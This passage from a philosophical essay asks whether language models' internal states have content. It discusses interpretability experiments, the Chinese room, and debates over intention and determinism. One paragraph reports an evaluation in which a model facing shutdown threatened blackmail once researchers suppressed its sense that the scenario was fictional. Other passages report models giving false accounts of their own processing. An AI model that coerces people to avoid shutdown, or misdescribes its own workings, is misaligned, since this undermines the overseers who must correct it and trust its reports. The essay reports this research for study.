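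This is a small version of Pylyshyn's story, and it shows that a non-living part can take over a neuron's role in a simple rhythm. The electronic neuron didn't release nitric oxide or protect any cell from harmful oxygen, so a replacement doesn't have to do everything a neuron does. But we can learn little about meaning from the experiment, because the rhythm drives muscles and it isn't obvious that any state in the circuit was about anything even before the replacement.

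### The whole brain of a fly

The question of content arises more directly with a much larger model, a simulation of the fruit fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. It has more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections, wired according to a detailed map of a real fly's brain. Each model neuron simply adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, and each connection either excites or inhibits the next cell. When the researchers activated the neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis for feeding. They also used the model to predict which neurons would matter for feeding and grooming, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of the predictions.

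The model leaves out most of the chemistry that Cao emphasises but still predicts some of what a fly does. This fits her optimism about specific abilities and suggests that wiring explains a good deal of how a taste leads to a movement. It doesn't show that the model could control a fly throughout its life, since hunger, sleep and learning all depend on chemicals that spread beyond single connections.

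It also doesn't show that the simulation has states about sugar. The researchers chose which cells to activate, and they call those cells sugar detectors because of what the corresponding cells do in a fly. On a causal theory, the simulation's states might come to be about sugar if a sensor connected them to real sugar. Searle would say that even then they would be about sugar only for the researchers. Accurate predictions aren't evidence for either view over the other, because both are compatible with a perfectly accurate simulation.

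### Drugs, injuries and a memory device

Alcohol muddles people's thoughts, an anaesthetic can stop them, and an injury to one part of the brain can take away a person's ability to understand speech. These effects are strong evidence that chemical processes in the brain cause our thoughts, but they don't show that only those processes could cause thought. Damaging a calculator's circuits can also stop it from adding, even though other kinds of circuit can add.

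In the best experiment of this sort that Searle can think of, removing some factor *x* from a human brain would always make the person unconscious, and putting it back would always restore consciousness. If snakes had *x* and mites didn't, we could reasonably infer that snakes were conscious and mites weren't. But Searle admits that reasoning from similar causes gives us only *sufficient* conditions for attributing mental states to other creatures. To know the necessary conditions, we would need a much richer theory than any we can now imagine. So even an ideal series of experiments on human chemistry wouldn't by itself show that a system with a different chemistry couldn't think.

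In experiments with prostheses, researchers change the mechanism and try to preserve the thought. In 2011, Theodore Berger and colleagues reported one on the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming memories. Their rats had to remember which of two levers they had just pressed and then choose the other one. The researchers modeled how firing in one region of the hippocampus normally led to firing in the next, and identified which patterns went with each lever. They then used a drug to disrupt the signals between neurons, which made the rats worse at the task. When a device stimulated the second region with patterns from their model, the rats' performance recovered.

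Robert Hampson and colleagues, including Berger, tried a similar method in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients looked at a picture and later had to pick it out from several others. In 2018, the team reported that stimulation based on each patient's own firing patterns improved memory by about 35 per cent. The device stimulated the patients' living neurons, so it didn't replace the hippocampus.

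In the rats, the stimulation carried information about which lever the animal had pressed, and the animal used it to choose. On Dretske's or Millikan's theory, the pattern was therefore plausibly about a lever, whether neurons or a computer supplied it. Searle could say that the device merely triggered living cells, as the demon did for Haugeland's Chinese speaker, and that those cells supplied the content. A larger prosthesis would leave fewer cells to supply it, but would not settle the matter. A patient whose brain was mostly silicon might describe her childhood home correctly and insist that she meant every word, and Searle would still say that she would do the same if her words no longer meant anything.

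## What has been found inside language models, and whether it amounts to content

Researchers can record every number inside a language model while it produces a sentence, change some of those numbers, and see what it produces instead. In this respect, language models are easier to study than a patient with a silicon brain, whose word is our only evidence that she means what she says. Researchers have found states in these models that seem to stand for board positions, countries and planned rhymes, but people disagree about whether those states are really about anything.

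### From text to vectors and back

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a *vector*, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every vector, based on that vector and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector in the sequence into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's connection strengths to make the actual next token in the training text more probable.

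A *probe* is a small, separate program that researchers train to read some fact off a model's vectors. For example, they might record a model's vectors for thousands of diary entries and train a probe to tell from those vectors whether it was raining on the day each entry describes. If the probe is also right about entries it wasn't trained on, the vectors carry information about rain. But the model may never use that information. To test whether it does, researchers carry out a *causal intervention*, in which they change a vector partway through the layers, let the model finish, and check whether its output changes as it should if the fact had been different.

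Before looking at results, we need to decide what would count as representing something. On a test that fits most causal and function-based theories, a state represents X if:

1. it varies with X,
2. the system uses it because it varies with X, and
3. it can be wrong about X.

Smoke varies with fire, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it is a candidate for representing fire only if some system uses it to learn about the fire. Probes can show that a state meets the first condition, and interventions can show that the model uses that state. Whether the state meets the "because" part of the second condition also depends on why it survived training. Wu proposes a similar test with a stricter third condition, which requires an error to count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not just in an observer's judgement.

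### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict moves in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over each other's discs. The training data contained only sequences of moves from about 20 million randomly generated games, with no rules or description of the board. The model's top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01 per cent of the time. A version trained without games that used a particular opening did almost as well on those games, so it wasn't just recalling games.

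The researchers trained probes to read from the model's vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with about 26 per cent for probes of a model with random connections. The researchers then altered the vectors so that a probe's output for a square would change, for example from black to white. After this intervention, the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

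In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler probes worked if they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". The model's states differed according to whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, which the first team hadn't expected. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states might in general be partly "alien", because training may lead a model to categorize things differently from how we do.

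The Othello states do well on the test. They vary with the position, the model uses them to predict moves, and they presumably survived training because they helped it do so. When researchers alter the states so that they are wrong about the game in progress, the model predicts moves that would be legal only if the altered states were right. But a computer generated the games, so there was never a physical board for the states to be about. They may be about positions in an abstract structure that a physical board would share. This is Fodor's problem of the tank and the rook again, even though nobody doubts that the model has a detailed inner map of something.

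### Steps that don't appear in the text

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published traces of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its answers. They built a more readable stand-in for part of the model, made of components called *features*, many of which are active only for one recognisable topic. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model produced "Austin". Features for Texas became active as it did so, though the prompt didn't mention Texas. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model produced "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined a two-step inference with something more like a memorised association.

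The same team had the model write a second line to rhyme with one about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model ended its line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they injected a chosen word in a test with 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word about 70 per cent of the time. So a model that produces one token at a time can have a state that concerns a later token and shapes the words leading up to it. The content is also less controversial than in the Dallas case, because a planned rhyme is about a word, and a language model does encounter words. The team said its methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

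The traces also include an error that researchers did not induce. Asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Certain features make the model decline such questions by default, and features for familiar names switch those default features off. Karpathy's name seems to have done this even though the model couldn't correctly name any of his papers. The resulting state looks like one that wrongly represents "I know the answer". But if it represents only "this name is familiar", it was correct, and the mistake lay in what the model did next. The frog and the pellet raised the same difficulty, and the trace doesn't settle which description is right.

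Models can also describe their own processing incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum in one pathway and working out the last digit in another, but it then described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school. Later in 2025, Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, tested whether models can report their internal states correctly. He added the vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's vectors during an unrelated exchange and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected thought and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it rarely reported one when he had injected nothing.

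In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the matching concept earlier, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. So its answer depended partly on its earlier states, not only on the text. A state that tracks another state in this way could represent it, though one that misses four injections out of five doesn't track them very well.

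### Words that a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for states that a model is ready to put into words. For any vector in the middle layers, they asked which words the model would be more likely to produce, now or later, if they changed that vector slightly.

Let h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> be the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and let h<sub>final,t′</sub> be the vector after the last layer, at the same position or a later one, t′. The *Jacobian* of the second with respect to the first is a table of rates. If raising the third number in the first vector by 0.01 raises the fifth number in the second by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. The researchers averaged these tables over positions and over a thousand passages of text:

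> J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>

Multiplying a vector by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words. In a single passage, a vector might lead to a word only because of something peculiar to that passage. Averaging across passages leaves the words the vector tends to produce in general. The researchers call the patterns found this way the *J-space*.

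Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers replaced one pattern inside Claude with another. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered "8", and the pattern for "spider" was active while it worked out the answer, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to four different questions: the capital became Beijing, the language Chinese, the continent Asia and the currency the yuan. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

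Another experiment used a passage in Spanish. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude named the language as French, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. More generally, when the researchers removed the J-space, Claude could still write fluently and pull facts out of a passage, but its success rate at multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero.

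These patterns can affect what a model does as well as what it says. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model never threatened blackmail, and early in the scenario its J-space contained patterns for "fake" and "fictional". When researchers switched off those patterns and related ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. A state that occurs in a staged scenario, and makes the model act as though the scenario is staged, has much of the role of a belief that it is staged.

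Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Much of this evidence also comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. However, Anthropic has released code for the core methods, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

A deeper doubt is whether the "spider" pattern is about spiders or about the word, since the method identifies the pattern by its tendency to make the model produce the word "spider". The change from 8 to 6 is compatible with either answer, because the words "spider", "legs" and "eight" go together in text just as the things do in the world. The phrase "the animal that spins webs" activated the pattern without containing the word, which is some reason to think the pattern isn't merely about the word.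 But all the evidence the model had about spiders during its training in next-token prediction came from what people wrote.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

Good predictions can give a misleading impression of what a model represents. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits from many solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small sample of the forces acting on the planets and had it predict the rest. According to Newton, the force between two bodies is proportional to m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r², where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. The formula was nonsensical, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.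 The model seems to have learned many local rules of thumb rather than a single law.

They found something similar with Othello. When they trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it sometimes produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. This doesn't contradict Li's result, since a probe may find information that a model doesn't rely on when it learns a new task. But it suggests that the model's states may track the possible moves more closely than the board, since training to predict moves wouldn't reward it for distinguishing boards that allow the same ones.

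The orbit experiment shows that we can't infer from a model's accurate predictions alone that it represents whatever a physicist would use to make them. The model's states could still be about planets. People had beliefs about the moon and predicted eclipses long before they knew Newton's law of gravitation.

### The argument that a model's words are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend a strong sceptical conclusion with two premises:

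1. A language model's outputs have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them.
2. Language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window", which could be about an animal or a cricket bat. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for an animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see what the object is and takes her to mean a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention must help determine what "bat" meant. They then generalise the argument. If Sita says that there is something in the boot, she may mean footwear or part of a car, depending on which variety of English she is speaking. Any string of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker needs some attitude that connects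 her with one set of conventions.

The intentions can be simple, since children use words meaningfully without thinking about conventions. On this account, Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal, rather than of the equipment, leads her to say "bat".

To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's tokens often aren't units of meaning, and that the letters of "bat" get the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same sort of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, so they see no way for it to encode that its vectors stand for words. They also say that a model asked how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU uses only statistics about tokens, whereas Sita would draw on her memories of the places.

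The point about the shared vector holds only at the start of the process. According to Gurnee and colleagues, a vector at the first layer encodes little beyond the identity of its token, and later layers add to it. By the middle layers, the vector for "bat" in a passage about caves can differ from the one in a passage about cricket. The swaps also show that an answer can depend on an intermediate state that doesn't correspond to any token in the question. If that state represents a spider, it plays much the same role as Sita's concept when she says "bat". So the second premise depends on whether such states represent anything, and how a model splits text into tokens doesn't settle that.

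Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a better argument when they imagine English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on that text would plausibly end up with the same connection strengths as a model trained on English, and give the same outputs. So nothing inside the model determines which language its words belong to. That seems right, but Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that what is inside a person doesn't determine what their words mean either. Anyone who accepts Putnam's conclusion will look for the difference between the two models in the histories of their words.

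Their first premise is also about outputs, and it may not extend to internal states. The woman at the window doesn't have to intend her belief to be about rain. An intention itself has content, so if every state with content needed an intention behind it, that intention would need another, and so on. So a model could have states with content even if its words were meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why the words seem meaningful. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, we assume "bat" means the animal because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false. They think we are pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer, and they call the result *ersatz* meaning. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a similar tendency as *linguistic pareidolia*, after the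 habit of seeing faces in clouds. Both are plausible accounts of how we would react to meaningless words, but we would react the same way if the words had meaning.

### Borrowing a community's words

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen compare ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student, Luke, who texts the same words. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this, while the ants have said nothing. Luke may know nothing else about Peano, so he differs from the ants because of where he got the name.

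They think a model is more like Luke than like the ants if it belongs to the same linguistic community. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If Izzy learned to use the screen and wrote about Peano, most of us would accept that he was referring to Peano. His case shows that isolation from the world needn't prevent reference, but Izzy is a person with a mind, so it doesn't show that a model can refer.

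Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can meet Kripke's condition of intending to use a name as others do, and they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. Kripke gives the example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark, and so is no longer using it for the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a general intention to follow the community wouldn't be enough for "bat", because the community uses the word for both the animal and the sports equipment.

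The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and drop the intention. They argue that theories of reference for people need adjusting before we apply them to machines, and propose that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad", a name that millions of people share. If the dominant source is a famous boxer, the model would refer to the boxer even while telling another Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the relevant source is the source of the model's internal state when it uses the name, and that this state can vary with context. They would then have to explain how a customer who wasn't in the training data could be the source of anything the model learned.

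Inherited reference depends little on what goes on inside the model, so it is easy to have but limited in what it can show. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the related objection that inherited reference explains how a model's words may be connected with earlier human uses but leaves something only partly described. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's *words* refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

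### Grounding through training, and belief

Coelho Mollo and Millière focus on the states themselves. They call their version of Harnad's problem the *vector grounding problem*, and they think a state is grounded if it carries information about something in the world and training selected it for doing so. They suggest that training for truthful answers can meet the second condition and, more tentatively, that training in prediction alone might meet it in narrow domains such as board games.

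One consequence is that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting words to the world. They illustrate this with the *sensorigraph*, an imaginary implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A model trained to continue such recordings would richly link words with sights and movements. But like a language model, it would only be predicting the next part of a sequence that people had produced. So linking words to images doesn't by itself connect either of them to the world. They are more hopeful about recent robots whose training depends on whether their actions succeed.

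Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the relevant kind of grounding is a direct connection with things in the world, but thinks the problem remains unsolved. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, Wojciech Kryszak asks why their conditions for grounding don't also cover an ordinary industrial controller, since engineers tune its states to guide successful behaviour too. Perhaps the conditions do cover it, since Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that grounding is enough for a mind. But then quite simple devices might have grounding, and a defender of machine belief needs to show something more.

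Goldstein and Levinstein argue that believing something takes both internal representations and stable dispositions to act on them. They conclude from experiments like the Othello studies that language models have robust internal representations by the standards of informational, causal, structural and function-based theories, but they find the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive. Later experiments give mixed evidence. In the blackmail test, one group of states affected what the model did over a whole scenario. After the swap from Spanish to French, however, Claude named one language and wrote in another, so no single belief about the language would explain everything it did. People can also fail to act on what they say, but we usually expect their beliefs to be more consistent than that.

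### How the evidence bears on each theory

| Theory of content | What the experiments support | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Role inside the system** (Block's narrow meaning) | One state, such as "France", contributes to many different inferences | Anything that fixes what the state refers to |
| **Role that reaches into the world** (Harman) | The same, and some models also take in images and use tools | Perception and action as rich as a person's |
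| **Asymmetric dependence** (Fodor) | Different descriptions can activate the same state | A reason to think the state depends on spiders and not on text about them |
| **Functions** (Dretske, Millikan) | Training plausibly kept the Othello states because they tracked the game | Evidence of what training selected the states in Claude to track |
| **Interpretation** (Dennett) | States that work like beliefs and plans help predict behaviour | Enough consistency to decide which beliefs to attribute |
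| **Consciousness** (Searle, and the stronger forms of phenomenal intentionality) | Nothing directly | Evidence that the model is conscious |

The evidence is strongest for the state's role inside the system, which interventions are designed to reveal. It is less clear what the state is about on Fodor's theory. Spiders affect a text-only model only because people write about them. If people stopped writing about them, spiders would no longer activate the state, but old text about spiders still would. The state may therefore be about text, much as the frog's state might have been about the frog's own retina. Having many ways to recognise a thing helps people avoid this problem, but a model's many routes to its "spider" state all go through text.

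On function-based theories, a state's content depends on why training preserved it, but a swap in a finished model shows only how the model uses the state now. To find out why training preserved it, researchers would have to follow the state through training and vary what the training rewarded. For instance, they could train one model to give true answers and another to give answers people find convincing, whether or not they are true, and then compare how the models' states respond when the true answer and the convincing one differ. For these theories, such an experiment would bear on content more directly than another successful swap.

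### Why Searle would be unmoved

Searle denied that a program would understand Chinese even if it reproduced every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. His argument therefore allows for programs with complex inner workings, and finding a map of a game board or a plan for a rhyme inside one does not contradict it.

Searle could put the spider experiment in the Chinese room. The man now multiplies long lists of numbers according to his rule book. Partway through, someone replaces one list with another, and as a result he hands out the symbol for "6" instead of the one for "8". He doesn't know that either list had to do with animals, but the researchers do, because they speak the language and labelled the lists. Searle would say that the lists' content is derived from the researchers.

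Searle would also reject the three-part test. By his standards, a state that varies with something, does a job because of that and sometimes fails at it has only as-if intentionality, unless it is conscious or could be. Gurnee and colleagues study states that a model can report and reason with, but they take no position on how these states relate to subjective experience. Searle would regard even a model's accurate report about its own states as just another output.

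The experiments do undermine one thing Searle said. In his response to the systems reply, he described the Chinese subsystem as knowing only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". That is a poor description of a system in which one state for "France" supports inferences about a capital, a currency and a continent. But Searle can revise the description and keep his conclusion by saying that the state for "France" is another squiggle with many connections. Someone who thinks content consists entirely of the right connections will find that answer empty. Searle thinks the Chinese room already shows that connections aren't enough, and swapping one vector for another could not show that he is wrong about that.

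## Whether intentions are compatible with determinism

A language model with fixed connection strengths should compute the same probabilities whenever it gets the same text. Some people conclude from this that it can't mean or intend anything, since it can only do what its program makes it do. That objection conflates the question of whether the states of a deterministic system can be about anything with the question of whether such a system can intend to do something and then do it.

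### Determinism and aboutness

Nobody knows whether the chemistry of the brain is deterministic. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, certain events have no sufficient cause, and it is unclear how much difference such events make to neurons. But we know that the woman at the window believes it is raining, and we wouldn't take that back if physicists proved determinism tomorrow. This suggests a symmetry argument:

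1. People's brain states are about things whether or not brain chemistry is deterministic.
2. So determinism doesn't by itself prevent a state from being about something.
3. So the fact that a computer is deterministic isn't by itself a reason to deny that its states are about anything.

Adding indeterminism to a computer wouldn't help it either. Suppose engineers connect one to a Geiger counter, so that radioactive decay affects its answers. If the decay has no sufficient cause, neither do the answers, but nobody would expect the counter to help the computer understand Chinese. The man in Searle's room wouldn't learn any Chinese if some of his rules told him to roll dice. Searle's case against programs therefore doesn't depend on whether they are deterministic.

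The main theories of content don't need indeterminism. Dretske's definition of information requires a signal to make something certain, which is if anything easier in a deterministic world. The symmetry argument shows only that an opponent needs a reason other than determinism to deny that a computer's states are about anything, not that the states are about something. At least one opponent would reject the argument's first premise, because he thought that a complete physical explanation of our movements would leave us with no beliefs or intentions.

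### The man on the ladder

A man's hat has blown onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it back. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagines that neuroscientists can explain all such movements by laws of the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m". The laws would cover every movement that isn't due to an outside push or pull, and they would never mention what anyone wanted or intended. He calls the view that there is a true theory of this kind *mechanism*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

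1. If mechanism is true, the man's neural states were sufficient for his movements on the ladder.
2. So he would have moved in the same way even if he hadn't intended to get his hat.
3. An intention causes a movement only if the movement wouldn't have occurred without it.
4. So his intention didn't cause his movements, and the same goes for everyone else's.
5. It is part of the concept of an intention that it leads to action when nothing gets in the way.
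6. So if mechanism is true, nobody has any intentions.

The fifth step needs some explanation. If the man knows where the ladder is, isn't afraid of heights, has no other reason to stay on the ground and still doesn't climb, then he didn't intend to get his hat. Malcolm thinks this follows from what "intend" means, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments could show at most that the word applies to nobody.

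He compares mechanism to a trick door. A man turns the knob and the door opens, but a hidden motor opens it at that moment and would have done so anyway, so the man didn't open the door. If a second motor turns the knob, he didn't turn the knob either. He can still claim to have moved his hand, until a neuroscientist offers a complete explanation of the movement that leaves out his intention.

Malcolm extends the argument to speech. Asserting something is an intentional act, so if mechanism were true, nobody could assert that it was. He doesn't think mechanism contradicts itself, since there could have been a world containing only creatures whose every movement had a neural explanation. He compares mechanism to the sentence "I am unconscious", which I can't truthfully assert, though other people can truthfully say it of me. But nobody at all could truthfully assert mechanism. He adds that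 if mechanism were true, no marks or sounds would mean anything, so he would reject the first premise of the symmetry argument.

The paradox about assertion doesn't independently support the argument, since it arises only if mechanism rules out intentions. In a postscript, Malcolm admits that he isn't entirely convinced that it does, and that he hasn't really proved that a movement can't have both a complete neural explanation and a complete explanation in terms of purposes.

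Determinism also matters less to the argument than it seems to. The threat comes from the completeness of the physical explanation. If the neural laws gave only probabilities, a neuroscientist who never mentioned the man's hat could still explain his movements as fully as anyone can. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) makes a similar point about compatibilists. On this view, their central belief is that free will can exist in a universe governed by impersonal mathematical laws, and they disagree among themselves about whether those laws involve chance.

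### Could both explanations be true?

Alvin Goldman, an American philosopher, replied to Malcolm the following year. He accepted that an intention usually causes a movement only if the movement wouldn't have occurred without it, but he denied that the second step follows from the first. A neural state can be sufficient for a movement while the intention is also necessary for it. Suppose the man is in neural state q when, and only when, he intends to get his hat. If he hadn't intended to get it, he wouldn't have been in state q, and his legs wouldn't have moved as they did.

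The trick door is different because the motor and the man are independent, so we can imagine him leaving the knob alone while the motor opens the door. To imagine the man on the ladder in the same neural state but without his intention, we have to assume that the intention doesn't depend on his neural state. Goldman and other physicalists deny that assumption.

Malcolm rejected the view that the intention is identical to a neural state. He thought it meaningless to look for an intention's location in the brain, and hopeless to explain how having an intention could be the same as having some neural property. But his critics don't need to show either. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* argues that he demands too much of a physicalist, who can hold that the man's wanting his hat corresponds to some complex arrangement in his brain on this occasion, even if no general law links wants of that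 kind to arrangements of that kind.

On this last view, a neural explanation and a purposive one don't compete. If my eyelid twitches, something in my body moved it and I didn't. If I wink, a physiologist can still trace the signals from my brain to my eyelid, but those signals are part of how I winked and don't show that I didn't. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* goes further and says that intentions explain *actions* and never, as such, cause muscles to contract. That is harder to accept, because the man couldn't have climbed the ladder without moving his legs. If his intention had no part in moving them, it is unclear how it explains his climbing.

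Davidson thought reasons had to be causes. Suppose the man also wants to inspect the gutters. Either want would make sense of his climbing the ladder, but he might have climbed it *because* he wanted his hat and not because of the gutters. Davidson argued in 1963 that the best account of this "because" is that wanting the hat caused him to climb and the other want didn't.

However, a belief or desire can cause an action without making it intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, Davidson held that beliefs and desires must both make sense of an action and cause it *in the right way*. In his best-known example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he lets go by accident. His desire caused the movement that would satisfy it, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Nobody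 has given a fully accepted account of what the right way is, which is a problem for any causal theory of intention, whether the agent is a person or a machine.

Davidson could avoid Malcolm's objection about properties because he identified particular mental events, not kinds of mental event, with neural events. On his view, the onset of this man's intention on this occasion is a neural event, but the onset of the same intention in another person might be a quite different kind of neural event.

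Dennett's 1973 reply addressed when one explanation should replace another. If a surgeon's electrode makes someone's arm go up, the arm would have gone up whatever she believed, so her beliefs don't explain the movement. But the man on the ladder would have climbed down if a neighbour had shouted that the hat had blown into the garden. A complete account of his neurons would include how they would have responded to the shout, so it would explain his sensitivity to reasons rather than disprove it.

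This distinction helps with another of Malcolm's examples, in which a boy runs after a ball. Malcolm imagines a technician who can explain every movement of the boy's limbs "without regard to the whereabouts of the ball". If the boy would have run to the same spot wherever the ball had gone, he wasn't chasing it. But an ordinary neural explanation would include signals from the boy's eyes, and those signals would have been different if the ball had rolled the other way. The ball therefore affects the boy's movements even if the technician never mentions it.

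Purposive explanations can also group cases that a neural explanation separates, such as the stockbroker's many ways of ordering the same shares. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* points out that no single chemical explanation covers all and only the episodes in which an animal looks for food.

*Malcolm's Argument*, a set of course notes, extends Malcolm's reasoning to machines, arguing that no machine ever acts autonomously because all machine behaviour has a complete physical explanation. But if mechanism is true, the same argument would show that people never act autonomously either. If Goldman or Dennett is right that the argument fails for people, it also fails for machines, and anyone who denies that a machine can act needs a different argument.

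### Which cause does the work?

Dretske described a soprano who sings a word at a pitch that shatters a glass. The glass would have shattered even if the word had meant something else. Intentions may work the same way. The neural event that is the man's intention might move his legs only because of its electrical and chemical properties, and not because it is about his hat.

The American philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into a general problem. Kim (1990), in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, defends the principle that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. He allows that the man's climbing can have both a neural and a purposive explanation, but his principle then requires at least one of them to be incomplete or to depend on the other. Vicente sets out the problem as three principles:

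- Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
- Mental events produce changes in the physical world.
- An effect can't have two causes that are both complete and independent.

*Kim on Overdetermination, Exclusion and Nonreductive Physicalism* (2003) gives an example of the difficulty. Ed's arm goes up because he wants to wave to a friend. By the first principle, something in his nervous system is sufficient to raise it. If his desire is a further, non-physical cause, then either it does nothing or his arm goes up from two separate causes, as when two bullets kill a man at once.

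Goldman's answer to Malcolm isn't enough to show that the intention caused the movement. He showed that the movement might not have happened without the intention, but one thing can depend on another in this way without being its effect. We can reliably predict where a car's shadow will be from where it was a second earlier, but the earlier shadow doesn't cause the later one, because the moving car produces both.

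Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, reports that in 1984 Kim was still willing to accept distinct mental causes, as long as they depended on the physical ones. Kim later came to think that the only solution was to reduce the mental to the physical, so that there is one cause under two descriptions. Liu denies that reduction is the only solution and proposes that mental and physical properties are identical only locally, so mental properties needn't be reducible to physical ones, or psychology to neuroscience. Either proposal would work as well for a machine as for a person. If the man's intention is a state of his neurons and has all of that state's effects, a robot's intention could be a state of its circuits.

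The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, prefers to keep the two levels distinct. He counts a mental state as the *difference-making cause* of an action if two things are true:

- Without that state, the person wouldn't have performed the action.
- With that state, the person would also have performed it in other similar circumstances.

The exact state of Ed's neurons may fail the first test. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, he would have been in a different exact state, but he would still have wanted to wave and his arm would still have gone up. His desire passes both tests. The dispute between List and Kim is therefore partly about what counts as a cause. If a cause is whatever makes the difference, the desire is a cause, and often a better candidate than the exact neural state. But if a cause has to produce its effect, as when one billiard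 ball moves another, it is still hard to see what the desire adds to what the neurons do.

Researchers test whether a state inside a language model makes a difference to its answer by swapping that state for another. Such experiments can show that a state with a certain role controls what the model does. They can't settle whether the state has this effect because of its content or only because of its numerical values, but no experiment on a person could settle the equivalent question about their mental states either.

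### An open future

Malcolm and Kim asked whether physical causes leave any role for intentions. The British philosopher Helen Steward thinks the problem is determinism itself. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that to act is to *settle* something, such as whether and when one's arm will move. Something can be settled at a moment only if it was open until then. If determinism is true, the distant past already fixed where everyone's arms would be today, so nobody ever settles anything, or acts. Steward thinks that people and many other animals obviously do act, so she concludes that determinism is false.

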